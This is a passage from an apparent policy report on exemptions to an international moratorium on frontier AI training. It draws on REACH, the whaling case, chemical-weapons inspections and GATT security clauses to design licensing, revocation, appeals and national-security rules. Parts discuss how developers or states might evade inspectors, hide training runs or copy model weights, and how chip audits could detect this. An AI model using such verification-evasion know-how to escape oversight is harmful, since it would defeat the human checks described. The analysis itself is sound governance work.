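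All four parties that requested extensions under the two treaties got them, so the reviews did little to screen out weak requests. The expiry dates seem to have mattered more, because a state that wanted to continue had to ask publicly and explain why. Cheaper alternatives, such as LED lamps, probably helped too. An AI authority could likewise expect many exemptions to lapse without a dispute if they expired automatically unless renewed.

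### Review periods and backlogs under REACH

REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, requires companies to get an authorisation to use certain substances of very high concern, such as some that cause cancer. According to *Granting of authorisations* (2018), each authorisation has a review period. If the holder submits a review report at least 18 months before the period ends, the authorisation stays valid until the European Commission decides to change or withdraw it. A company that applies for its first authorisation by the deadline can also keep using the substance while it waits for a decision.

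The Commission has three months to draft a decision after receiving its expert committees' opinions, but it took 14.5 months on average, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*. The Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* reports that the time from those opinions to a final decision reached 54 months in some cases. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, found that more than 90 per cent of applicants had applied in time to keep using their substance. These applicants do not have to follow any new conditions until the Commission decides.

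The Ombudsman warned that some companies might file incomplete applications to gain time. The Commission blamed the delays on a surge in applications, disagreements among member states and new court rulings. Applications did arrive unevenly, with 77 in 2016 and 6 in 2018, but the Ombudsman found that the Commission had not addressed its own slow procedures. In June 2025 she upheld her finding of maladministration.

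Periodic review still seems to have reduced the use of these chemicals. The European Chemicals Agency's *Socio-economic impacts of REACH authorisations* (2021) compared 24 original applications with the requests at review. The total fell from 19,000 tonnes a year to less than 1,000. The agency helps to run the system it was assessing, but a drop of that size is hard to dismiss. Its committees also recommended review periods that averaged 2.7 years shorter than applicants had proposed.

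The institute could complete seven 60-day runs in 14.5 months. A pending renewal should therefore never extend permission to train. It should extend permission to keep a finished model under the existing conditions, so that hospitals don't lose the model just because officials are late.

### Suspension and revocation

The carve-out clause in the November 2025 draft has no procedure for revoking an exemption. REACH has a useful test, under which the Commission can change or withdraw an authorisation if circumstances have changed so that it would no longer grant the same one, or if a suitable alternative has appeared. It can suspend the authorisation during the review if there is a serious and immediate risk. In both cases it must act proportionately.

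The table applies a similar approach to the institute. Many of these problems would appear in the incident reports and records that the institute files during the run.

| Problem | Immediate step | When to revoke |
|---|---|---|
| Test score above the forecast range | Stop at the latest checkpoint | Reviewers would have refused the run if they had known |
| Unlicensed training | Stop the run and seal all copies | The breach was deliberate or repeated |
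| False statement in the application | Stop if the statement concerned risk | The truth would have changed the decision |
| Theft or unexplained access | Cut off access to the model | The institute cannot secure the remaining copies |
| Missing records | Demand an explanation within a day; stop if none comes | The institute cannot account for the chip-hours |
| A smaller method now works | None | Normally never; refuse renewal instead |

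Suspension should require little proof. A two-week halt would cost about $1 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the possible harm were $10 billion, the halt would be worthwhile whenever the chance of that harm during those two weeks was above one in 10,000.

To revoke the licence, the authority should have to show that the facts behind its decision are more likely true than not. If those facts cast doubt on the model's safety, the institute should have to prove that it can continue safely. The same arithmetic would support revoking the licence on slight suspicion, since all the institute's computing time costs only about $4 million. But developers would then have a strong reason to hide worrying test results, and a rival government could end a project with a vague accusation.

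An inspector could order a halt of up to 48 hours, which the authority could extend to 14 days. By then the authority should have lifted the halt, changed the licence or revoked it. If it missed that deadline, a more senior official should decide while the run stayed halted. The institute could use its chips for other lawful work in the meantime, which would reduce the cost of the delay.

Inspectors should cut off access before notifying the developer. A fair procedure normally gives notice before a penalty, but here notice could give a dishonest developer time to copy the model. At one gigabyte a second, copying the institute's 100-gigabyte model takes less than two minutes. Inspectors should then give written reasons the same day and allow perhaps ten days for a reply. The institute could contest any revocation that followed.

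### What happens to the model

If the authority revoked the licence on day 55 of the 60-day run but only stopped further training, the institute would lose very little, because it could still use the latest checkpoint. South Korea's ban on making and selling more foam had a similar problem, because it did nothing about the stockpiles.

A revocation order should cover at least the following:

- **Weights and checkpoints.** Inspectors should seal these first, because deleting them would destroy evidence and make a successful appeal pointless. Once the case is over, they should watch the institute delete a dangerous model. If the institute lied but the model is safe, another public body could take it over and continue to serve the hospitals.
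- **Copies.** The custody reports should show where every copy is, and each holder should return or delete its own. The fewer copies the licence allows from the start, the easier this will be.
- **Code and data.** Anyone with both could train a similar model in another 60 days. The authority should seal the prepared training files, but the institute would need to keep its original medical records to treat patients.
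- **Models trained on its answers.** A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would provide a billion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on them would take about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, far too little to need approval. The licence should therefore ban this kind of training, and the order should cover any model that breaks the ban.

There is some precedent for ordering a company to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The order applied to one company under US jurisdiction, so the FTC did not have to deal with copies held by a foreign government.

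Hospitals would also need time to replace the model, so if the authority revoked the licence for a reason unrelated to danger, it could let them keep using the model for 90 days. REACH similarly requires a company to plan its move to an alternative when one becomes available. A dangerous model would have to go offline at once, so hospitals should have a backup before they start to rely on the model.

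Once a method is published, the authority cannot recall it. After a discovery as valuable as the transformer, a run of 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP could achieve what previously took 10^24. The authority could respond by lowering the training cap, but this would affect every developer, including many that had nothing to do with the exempted run.

### Renewal and relaxing the ban

When the institute applies to renew its licence, reviewers have to judge only one model and its safeguards. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how governments might decide when to relax the moratorium for everyone. A "relaxation condition" is a condition for raising the limit on training, and a "termination condition" is one for ending the agreement.

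Finke surveyed eight treaties on arms control and the environment. None specified what would have to be achieved for the treaty to end. They mainly covered early withdrawal by individual states. Finke then graded seven possible approaches on how accurately they track the risk, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and how much precedent they have.

| Approach | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
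|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

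These grades are one researcher's judgement. The medium grade for an absence of incidents seems generous because, as Finke acknowledges, a quiet period with current models reveals little about stronger ones. Someone who wanted the ban to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so the members would have time to respond if an outside state started to catch up. If no outside state could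 realistically develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

The moratorium's five-year limit is the weakest part of this plan. Unlike the expiry of an exemption, which restores the ban, the expiry of the moratorium would let everyone train. A government that wanted the moratorium to end might only have to refuse an extension. It would be safer for the ban to continue by default until the parties accept the relaxation conditions, although fewer states might then join.

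The record of exempted runs could help the new organisation write those conditions. If the authority had approved, say, twenty similar medical models and the forecasts had proved accurate, it could refer that class of model to the organisation instead of renewing each licence indefinitely. But those runs would have taken place under inspection, so their safety would not show that such runs would be safe without inspection.

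If its government decided to withdraw from the agreement, the institute could complete two 60-day training runs during a four-month notice period, and the government could then use the models without inspection. The agreement should suspend a state's exemptions for new training as soon as the state gives notice, and require it to delete exempted models or move them to another member before it leaves. A government that had already decided to leave might ignore both rules, so reviewers should consider that risk before they grant an exemption.

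## Appeals by applicants and challenges by other states

The health institute might want to contest a refusal, an expensive condition or a revocation. Another government might object that the institute should never have received a licence. No training happens while the institute appeals against a refusal, but if another state challenges a licence, the institute can keep training at 5 × 10^22 FLOP a day and finish in 60 days, perhaps before anyone has ruled.

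### Appealing to the official in charge

American exporters have a fairly weak right of appeal. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, any person "directly and adversely affected" by most of the Bureau's decisions can ask the Under Secretary who heads it to reconsider. The main rules are:

- The appeal must arrive within 45 days of the date on the notice and explain in full why the decision should change.
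- The appellant can ask for an informal hearing, but the Under Secretary can refuse.
- The Under Secretary must decide within "a reasonable time" and give written reasons. That decision is final.
- The original decision stays in force in the meantime unless the Under Secretary suspends it.

An exporter that lost because of the Under Secretary's own policy would have to ask the same person to change it.

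Companies have little recourse in court because the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section exempts export controls from the provisions that people normally use to challenge a federal agency's decision. A company can still argue that the Bureau violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers, but such claims rarely succeed. Changji Esquel, a textile maker in Xinjiang, argued that the Bureau had exceeded its powers by putting the company on the Entity List. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the listing. If a case depends on classified information, the government can show it to the judge without showing it to the company.

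### An independent board of appeal

The European Chemicals Agency has a Board of Appeal, whose chair and two other members may not do any other work for the agency. A company has three months to appeal, and the agency's director can then correct the decision within 30 days. Otherwise, the board can make any decision the agency could have made, or send the case back. The losing side can then go to the EU's General Court.

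The board does overrule the agency. In 2013 it annulled an order that Honeywell test a refrigerant on rabbits, because the agency had not shown that the test was proportionate. But Honeywell had appealed in 2011, so the independent review was not quick. The board also cannot review authorisations to use dangerous chemicals, because the European Commission grants those, so companies have to contest them in court.

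An appeal to the board automatically suspends the agency's decision. This works well for a company that the agency has ordered to run a test, since the company can wait for the outcome of the appeal before it spends money or harms animals. The same rule would not suit AI exemptions, because suspending a refusal would not give the institute a licence, and suspending a revocation would let it resume a run that inspectors had just stopped.

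### How an appeal could work for AI

The institute should be able to appeal if the authority broke its own procedure, got an important fact wrong, treated a similar applicant better or missed a deadline. New evidence about the model belongs in a new application. Hospitals that rely on a finished model might also have a right to appeal, but only against a revocation.

The institute could train during an appeal against a condition if it obeyed that condition. During an appeal against a revocation, the run would stay halted and the model sealed, but nobody could delete the model. The panel could have 30 days to decide, which would give it time to read the file without delaying a sound project so long that it failed.

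Whether the panel can grant a licence itself matters a great deal, because only refused applicants appeal. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that nine reviewers are each right 70 per cent of the time and approval takes six votes. Suppose also that every refused applicant appeals to three judges, who are each right equally often and decide independently by majority.

| Appeal rule | Bad applications approved | Good applications approved |
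|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 2.5% | 73% |
| Panel can grant the licence | 24% | 94% |
| Panel can only order a new review by nine others | 3.1% | 88% |

If the panel can grant licences, it approves more than nine times as many bad applications as the board would alone. Ordering a new review recovers most of the wrongly refused projects at little extra risk. The panel should therefore send any safety question back for a new decision, with a deadline. It could safely replace a condition unrelated to safety, such as a fee, and restore a licence the authority revoked because of a plain factual mistake.

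### Whaling in the Antarctic

The closest precedent for a challenge by another state concerns permits to kill whales. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. The Commission was to assess the moratorium's effects and consider new catch limits by 1990, according to *Whaling in Japan* by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but the moratorium has never ended.

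Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention makes an exception that lets any government permit its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it thinks fit. The commission's Scientific Committee comments on the plans first but cannot block them.

Japan objected to the whaling moratorium, withdrew its objection in 1986 and began a research programme in the Antarctic the following season. The programme killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. In November 2005 Japan started a larger programme, JARPA II, without waiting for the Scientific Committee's final review of the first. ILA Reporter's *Whaling Case Revisited* (2015) recounts that Australia sued Japan on 31 May 2010, after direct negotiations and discussions in the commission had failed.

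In *Whaling in the Antarctic*, a case before the International Court of Justice, Japan argued that the government issuing a permit was best placed to judge the research, and that the court should check only for arbitrary decisions or bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, Japan accepted a stricter test, that its decision had to be objectively reasonable. The court held that whether a state's whaling is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception".

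The judges considered whether the programme involved scientific research, and whether its design and implementation were reasonable for achieving its stated aims. Japan had to explain the objective basis for its permits. The judges declined to define "scientific research", or to decide whether Japan's aims were important or its methods were the best available. Japan could sell the meat to fund the research, but it could not raise money by killing more whales than the research justified.

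The comparison between Japan's targets and its catches was especially damaging.

| Species | Yearly target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850, give or take 10% | 853 in 2005–06, but 170 in 2010–11 and 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50, after a two-year trial with a target of 10 | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50, after the same trial with a target of zero | None |

Japan said it could get useful results from the smaller catches, yet it never lowered its targets. It justified the minke target partly by its plan to model competition among whale species, but its main ship could not haul larger whales aboard. It blamed sabotage by activists for some of the shortfall in minke whales. The judges found this plausible, but noted that the minke catch had already fallen to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the incidents Japan described.

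The judges also found no evidence that Japan had studied whether other methods would let it kill fewer whales. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales and had nothing to do with the programme's stated aims. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency had told a parliamentary committee that the programme was necessary for a stable supply of minke meat.

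On 31 March 2014 the court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits fell outside the exception. According to the International Court of Justice's summary, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the court ordered Japan to revoke them and to grant no more under JARPA II. But it also found, by 13 votes to 3, that Japan had met its duty to submit its plans for scientific review. An exemption can evidently satisfy all the procedural rules and still be unjustified.

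### What Japan did next

Japan caught no whales in the Antarctic in 2014–15, but it was already planning another research programme, NEWREP-A. A review of the proposal concluded that it did "not demonstrate the need for lethal sampling", according to Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* (2015). Japan went ahead anyway. On 6 October 2015 it withdrew disputes about living marine resources from the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, leaving them to the procedures of the UN law of the sea convention. Japan had already narrowed its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in 2007, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, by excluding cases from any state that accepted that jurisdiction solely to sue Japan.

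The IWC's *Total Catches* lists catches of 335, 335, 333 and 334 minke whales for the next four Antarctic seasons, compared with 251 in the last season before the judgment. Japan gave notice in December 2018 that it was leaving the convention, and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters on 1 July 2019, according to the Government of Japan's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020). It also stopped whaling in the Southern Ocean, and Australia's ministers welcomed this as making the area "a true sanctuary for whales" (Payne and Ley, 2019, *Japan withdraws from the International Whaling Convention*).

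The judgment ended one programme and probably reduced the planned size of its successor, whose catches were well below the old target. But Japan stopped whaling in the Antarctic only when it left the treaty and so no longer needed an exception. A country that left an AI moratorium could start training without limits.

The court's test would still be useful for AI. Suppose a laboratory received licences for 3 × 10^24 FLOP a year for safety research, used a tenth of that, published almost nothing and kept requesting the same amount. Judges could find its licences unreasonable without choosing between rival theories of alignment. But the test only covers whether a project suits its own aims, and a run that does may still be dangerous, so a court reviewing an AI exemption would also have to consider whether the evidence supported the authority's finding on risk.

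A court hearing these challenges would need jurisdiction over the states involved. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1986, and China does not accept it either. An AI treaty would therefore need its own clause on disputes, with no reservations allowed. A state that later rejected the dispute procedure should lose its exemptions on the same day.

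### Challenge inspections under the chemical treaty

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of a violation can start by asking it for an explanation, directly or through the Executive Council. The other state must answer within ten days.

The accusing state can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in the accused state. The inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification, and the accused state cannot refuse it (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). The Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 of 41, vote to do so within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. If the Council later finds that the request was abusive, it considers whether the accuser should pay some of the cost.

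The inspected state can cover sensitive papers and equipment, and can delay entry to the site until 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country. In that time, the health institute could do about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP of training or wipe many disks.

No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, even over Syria's use of chemical weapons. Governments may have feared that inspectors would find nothing, or that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. The right to request an inspection may deter some violations even if no state uses it, but it is a weak basis for policing exemptions. Routine inspections of every exempted training run would not require any government to make an accusation.

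### Articles XI and XII of the November 2025 draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues copies this structure but gives the accused state more power. Under Article XI, a state with a concern about another state notifies that state, the Director-General and the Executive Council. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that fails, the complaining state can ask the Council to help settle the matter or to order a challenge inspection.

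Such an inspection needs consensus in the Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres, whereas a state accused under the chemical treaty has no vote. Both states involved must also approve the inspectors. After the Council calls for an inspection, the host country has 24 hours to grant access, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

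If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or restrictions, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions. That finding also seems to need consensus. The draft gives courts no role, although its commentary notes that the chemical treaty encourages states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice.

The United States and China can challenge an exemption more simply, because each can veto it at any time. A country outside the Council, such as India, would have to persuade one of them to use its veto. If the technical body ordered a pause in an American training run, the United States could presumably veto the order, since the veto covers all of that body's decisions.

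Article XII allows protective actions, including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes, when there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. States should try sanctions and similar measures first, except in an emergency. A state that acts must publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and the other parties agree not to retaliate if the action meets the requirements. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but an attacker that sits on the Council could block a finding against itself.

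A run that stays within its licence should not qualify as a target for protective actions. But Article I separately bans seeking to develop superintelligence, and a hostile government could argue that the institute was using its medical licence as cover for doing so. The agreement should bar protective actions against an exempted run until inspectors have visited and a panel has ruled, unless the developer refuses to stop.

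### Whether a court could act within 60 days

Scher and colleagues hope that deadlines of hours and days will persuade states to wait for a ruling before they act. The table compares several procedures with the institute's run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Procedure | Time taken | Training possible meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation under Article XI | 5 days | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Explanation under the chemical treaty | 10 days | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
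| Emergency order in Ukraine v. Russia (2022) | 18 days | 9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Emergency order in The Gambia v. Myanmar (2020) | 73 days | The whole run |
| Judgment in the whaling case | 1,400 days | 23 whole runs |

A final judgment from the International Court of Justice would come far too late to stop an exempted training run. During the whaling case, Japan killed 794 whales over four Antarctic seasons. But the court can quickly order emergency measures to prevent irreparable harm while a case is pending. In 1999 it took one day to order the United States to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen.

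In 1999, the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to halt Walter LaGrand's execution one day after Germany applied, but Arizona executed him the day the order was issued. In 2022, the court took less than three weeks to order Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ignored the order. A court could therefore rule before a 60-day training run ended, but its order would matter only if someone on site could enforce it. Under a moratorium, inspectors at the data centre could stop the run. They should have a standing duty to do so when a court or panel orders it, without waiting for the developer's government to agree.

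### Automatic suspension and its abuse

Instead of relying on a fast court, the rules could require a training run to stop as soon as it is challenged. A 14-day halt would cost the institute only about $1 million, while a dangerous run could do irreversible harm, so one short halt is worth the cost even if most challenges are wrong.

American government contracting already uses automatic suspension. If a losing bidder promptly protests to Congress's audit agency, work on the contract normally stops for up to 100 days while the agency decides, though officials can override the halt in urgent cases. About half of these protests have led to some relief in recent years, often because the department chose to correct a mistake, so suspension has evidently not attracted only frivolous complaints. But a losing bidder has reason to protest sparingly because it wants to win later contracts from the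 same government, while a rival state may simply want the project to fail.

Repeated challenges are the main danger. If five states each imposed a 14-day halt, the institute's run would take 130 days instead of 60. The halts would cost about $5 million, more than the computing time for the entire run. A state that could file a new challenge every two weeks could keep the run from ever finishing, which would amount to a veto.

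Much of the lost training time is avoidable if states have to object early. The institute files its advance declaration 60 days before training starts. Other states could have the first 30 days to challenge the licence, and a panel could have the next 30 to rule, so the dispute would not delay training. After that, only new evidence should stop the run, such as a false declaration or an alarming test result.

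A late challenge could then work as follows:

1. The challenging state names the fact it disputes and gives its evidence to a standing panel, in secret if necessary.
2. Inspectors halt the run for up to 14 days. All states share a single automatic halt per run, and further halts need the panel's permission.
3. An odd number of panel members, none of them from either state, examine the site's records and rule by majority.
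4. The panel lets the run continue, changes its conditions or sends the licence back to the authority. If it misses its deadline, the run stays halted and substitute members decide within three days.

If the panel misses its deadline, the training run stays halted, which protects against allowing a dangerous run by mistake. Neither state can prolong the halt by refusing to attend, because neither has a seat on the panel.

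The panel should punish bad faith, such as invented evidence, but not an honest suspicion that proves wrong. If it punished honest mistakes, states might become as reluctant to bring challenges as they have been to request challenge inspections. A $1 million deposit would deter a small country more than the United States or China, either of which might gladly pay that to delay a rival. A better penalty would be to take away, for a year, the state's right to have a training run suspended automatically when it brings a challenge. It could still bring challenges, but the run would continue unless the panel ordered a halt.

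The institute should also recover the money and time it lost. The state that brought the abusive challenge could cover the cost of the idle chips, and the authority could extend the licence by the length of the halt. The authority should not raise the FLOP ceiling, because a delay does not justify training a larger model.

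## National-security exceptions

If another state challenges a government's training run, the government could reply that the run is a matter of national security and that no panel may examine it. The success of this reply depends on whether the moratorium has a security exception, a rule that lets a state do banned training for defence or intelligence. The health institute has to persuade reviewers that its run is safe, but a state using a security exception might not have to tell anyone that its run exists.

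### Why governments would want one

Armed forces want AI for tasks such as reading satellite images, planning supplies and translating intercepted messages. They could do much of this with existing models. But the November 2025 draft would give the technical body's staff access to the training data for larger runs. A defence ministry would be reluctant to show foreigners its satellite images, because they reveal what its satellites can detect.

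Cyber defence is a stronger reason for an exception. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its systems before an attacker gets in. But the same model can find flaws in other countries' systems, so an exception for cyber defence would in practice permit cyberweapons too.

Governments would also fear that a rival was cheating. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A government with so little time to react might want a secret programme in reserve.

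### How an exception could empty the rule

The United States and China have the most capable AI developers, and both could describe almost any frontier model as important to their security. A national-security exception would therefore exempt the states most able to train a dangerous system while still binding universities and smaller countries.

It would also make each side more suspicious. Let *q* be the probability, in one government's view, that its rival is training in secret. Let *L* be the loss if the rival gets ahead, and *R* the cost and risk of a secret run of its own. The government has a reason to start training when:

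*qL* > *R*

If *L* is ten times *R*, the government starts training once it puts *q* above 10 per cent. Under a ban with inspections, it might put *q* at 5 per cent and hold back. If both sides may lawfully train in secret, its estimate could easily rise to 20 per cent. The rival would make the same calculation, and its preparations would confirm the first government's fears.

Secret runs can also go wrong in the same ways as civilian ones, with fewer people able to notice. Secrecy does not guarantee good security either. In 2024, Belfield noted that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. That level should stop criminal gangs, but not the most capable foreign intelligence agencies.

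### The self-judging clause in trade law

The best-known security exception is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that limits trade barriers. It lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or is taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations". A state may also withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to those interests.

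Some governments read the security exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) as self-judging, meaning that a state decides for itself when the exception applies, without outside review. The wording is loose enough to allow unexpected uses. In 1975, for example, Sweden restricted shoe imports, arguing that it needed a domestic shoe industry in case of war.

The first ruling on the clause came in April 2019, in a case called Russia – Traffic in Transit. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia answered that no panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the GATT, could review its security measures, and the United States supported it on this point. The panel disagreed and set three tests:

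1. A war or emergency must exist as a matter of fact, which the panel decides. Ordinary political or economic disputes are not enough.
2. The state must identify its essential security interests in good faith. It has wide freedom to choose them, but it has to explain more if the situation is far from armed conflict.
3. The measures must have a plausible connection with those interests. If they do, the state decides whether they are necessary.

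Russia won, because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency. But a government can fail the tests. In 2020 another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, but found no plausible link between that emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster.

In 2018, the United States imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium. It argued that cheap imports threatened industries its military needed. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye brought cases, and in December 2022 panels ruled against the tariffs, finding that a worldwide surplus of metal was not an emergency in international relations.

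The United States rejected the rulings, insisted that the WTO could not review a member's security decisions, and kept the tariffs. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States was blocking the appointment of judges. The appeals left the rulings without legal effect. In 2025 the United States raised the steel tariff to 50 per cent.

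The 2019 tests would work poorly for an AI moratorium, even if every state obeyed them. A crisis over Taiwan would satisfy the first test just when a race to train stronger models would be most dangerous. A state could withhold the code and data a panel needed to apply the third test. The panels were also slow. Ukraine waited about two and a half years for its ruling, and China waited more than four and a half for the steel ruling, while the institute's training run would take 60 days.

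Removing the words "which it considers" from a security exception would help a little. In 1986 the International Court of Justice reviewed American support for armed rebels in Nicaragua under a treaty whose security exception lacked those words. The court pointed out that the GATT's exception includes them, and decided for itself that the American actions were not necessary. But the United States had refused to take part in that stage of the case, and it ignored the judgment.

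### Submarine fuel and paragraph 14

Nuclear safeguards offer a more careful design. States without nuclear weapons promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build them, and accept inspections of their nuclear material by the IAEA. The treaty doesn't ban nuclear-powered submarines, whose reactors navies want to keep secret. Paragraph 14 of the standard inspection agreement, known as INFCIRC/153, therefore lets a state withdraw material from inspection for a permitted military use:

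1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity. It confirms that it will not use the material for weapons and that the activity breaks no earlier promise to use the material peacefully.
2. The two agree on an arrangement that specifies, as far as possible, how long or in what circumstances inspections will stop.
3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material.
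4. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The state cannot end inspections on its own, because the IAEA has to agree to the timing, procedures and reporting. The IAEA doesn't approve the military activity or see classified information about it.

No state had completed such an arrangement by the end of 2025, though Brazil and Australia were still in talks with the IAEA. Brazil, which is building a nuclear-powered submarine, opened discussions in 2022 under a similar provision in its own agreement. Australia began negotiations in 2023, after agreeing to acquire submarines with American and British help. The IAEA's head had promised to bring any result to the agency's board.

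The two cases differ in how much inspectors could check. Australia plans to receive reactors as sealed units and has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Removing the fuel would be difficult and would put the submarine out of action. Brazil makes its own fuel, so its arrangement must specify the stage of production at which inspections stop. China has objected to the Australian plan because the reactors use weapons-grade uranium.

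An AI treaty could apply the same procedure to chips. If a state withdrew 1,460 H100-equivalents for 60 days, the chips could perform at most about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP at their full rated speed. Inspectors would know this limit without knowing what the chips were doing.

But they would learn much less when the chips came back. They can weigh and analyse uranium that returns from a submarine, but a returned chip carries no reliable record of what it trained. The state could also keep and copy the model. Paragraph 14 is also limited as a precedent because it governs states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises, which include the United States and China, don't have to put their military material under inspection.

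### Outright exclusion in the EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. No one has to apply for the exclusion, notify the Commission or register the system.

The EU's AI Act excludes national security mainly because the EU's founding treaties leave it to the member states. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence and does not require states to apply it to their national-security activities.

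The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the exception in the EU law. A system that a company sells to both armies and hospitals has to comply, and a military system has to comply once it moves to civilian use. Applying the law at that point is sensible for product rules, because a regulator can check the system before civilians use it. It would be too late for a moratorium, which is meant to stop training. A company could train a huge model under a defence contract, and the authority would first hear of it when the company wanted to sell it to the public.

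### What the 2025 draft and the Sanders–Casar bill provide

The November 2025 draft has no national-security exception, and its carve-outs depend only on safety. Large military runs need the same two signatures as civilian ones, so an American inspector would have to approve training inside a Chinese military data centre, and vice versa.

Several provisions make allowances for security. A state can move AI chips in an emergency and report it afterwards. Sensitive sites can have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. Scher and colleagues explain that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but that someone must still verify that their data centres are not doing dangerous work. The draft doesn't explain how lighter monitoring would fit with the rule that inspectors be present for training. If officials resolved this conflict in favour of secrecy,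 these sites would gain an exception without a vote.

A state may also withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its "supreme interests" at risk. The state alone makes that decision, but it must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

Sanders and Casar mention no security exception in their summary, which describes a ban on any "person or entity" developing superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The Pentagon could therefore train models with up to ten times as many operations as the treaty draft allows without an exception to the pause. The ban on dangerous traits would be a bigger obstacle. Reason reports that one of the listed traits is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers,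 which a good cyber-defence model would probably have.

The bill could still exempt federal agencies by accident. American courts presume that the word "person" in a law does not include the federal government, as the Supreme Court confirmed in Return Mail v. Postal Service in 2019. The Pentagon could therefore argue that the bill does not bind it. A sentence in the definitions stating that "person" includes federal agencies would settle the question.

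### Five remedies

The table compares ways to prevent or limit a security exception. Under the last method, an exception ends on a fixed date unless the rival power agrees to extend it, so it can end without the consent of the state using it.

| Remedy | What the state must reveal | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exception | All large clusters, including military ones, and any large training run on them | Lawful secret training above the cap | Hidden sites |
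| Fixed joint allowance | The site, its chips and its power use | Secret training beyond an agreed amount | A dangerous run within the allowance |
| Cleared inspectors from the rival power | Code and data, to a few people | Most false descriptions of a run | Leaks, and disputes over who gets clearance |
| Notification without detail | That a run exists, its approximate size and its dates | Some surprises and false alarms | False or missing notices |
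| Expiry unless the rival agrees to extend | Enough to justify an extension | A temporary exception becoming permanent | Everything done before the expiry date |

A moratorium with no national-security exception is less intrusive if inspectors can tell training from other work without seeing secret data. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. A military data centre wired with slow cables could run existing models on secret data but would struggle to train a large new one, so inspectors would need to check only the cables. Belfield describes another method, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to random chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work.

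A fixed allowance would give each power the same amount of secret training. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a precedent. It limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each side kept its bomb designs secret while the other measured the explosions from a distance. Disagreements over those measurements helped delay the treaty from taking effect until 1990.

For AI, a limit on hardware would be easier to check than a promise about FLOP. Suppose the allowance is 10^25 FLOP a year. At full rated speed, the largest number of H100-equivalents a site could have is:

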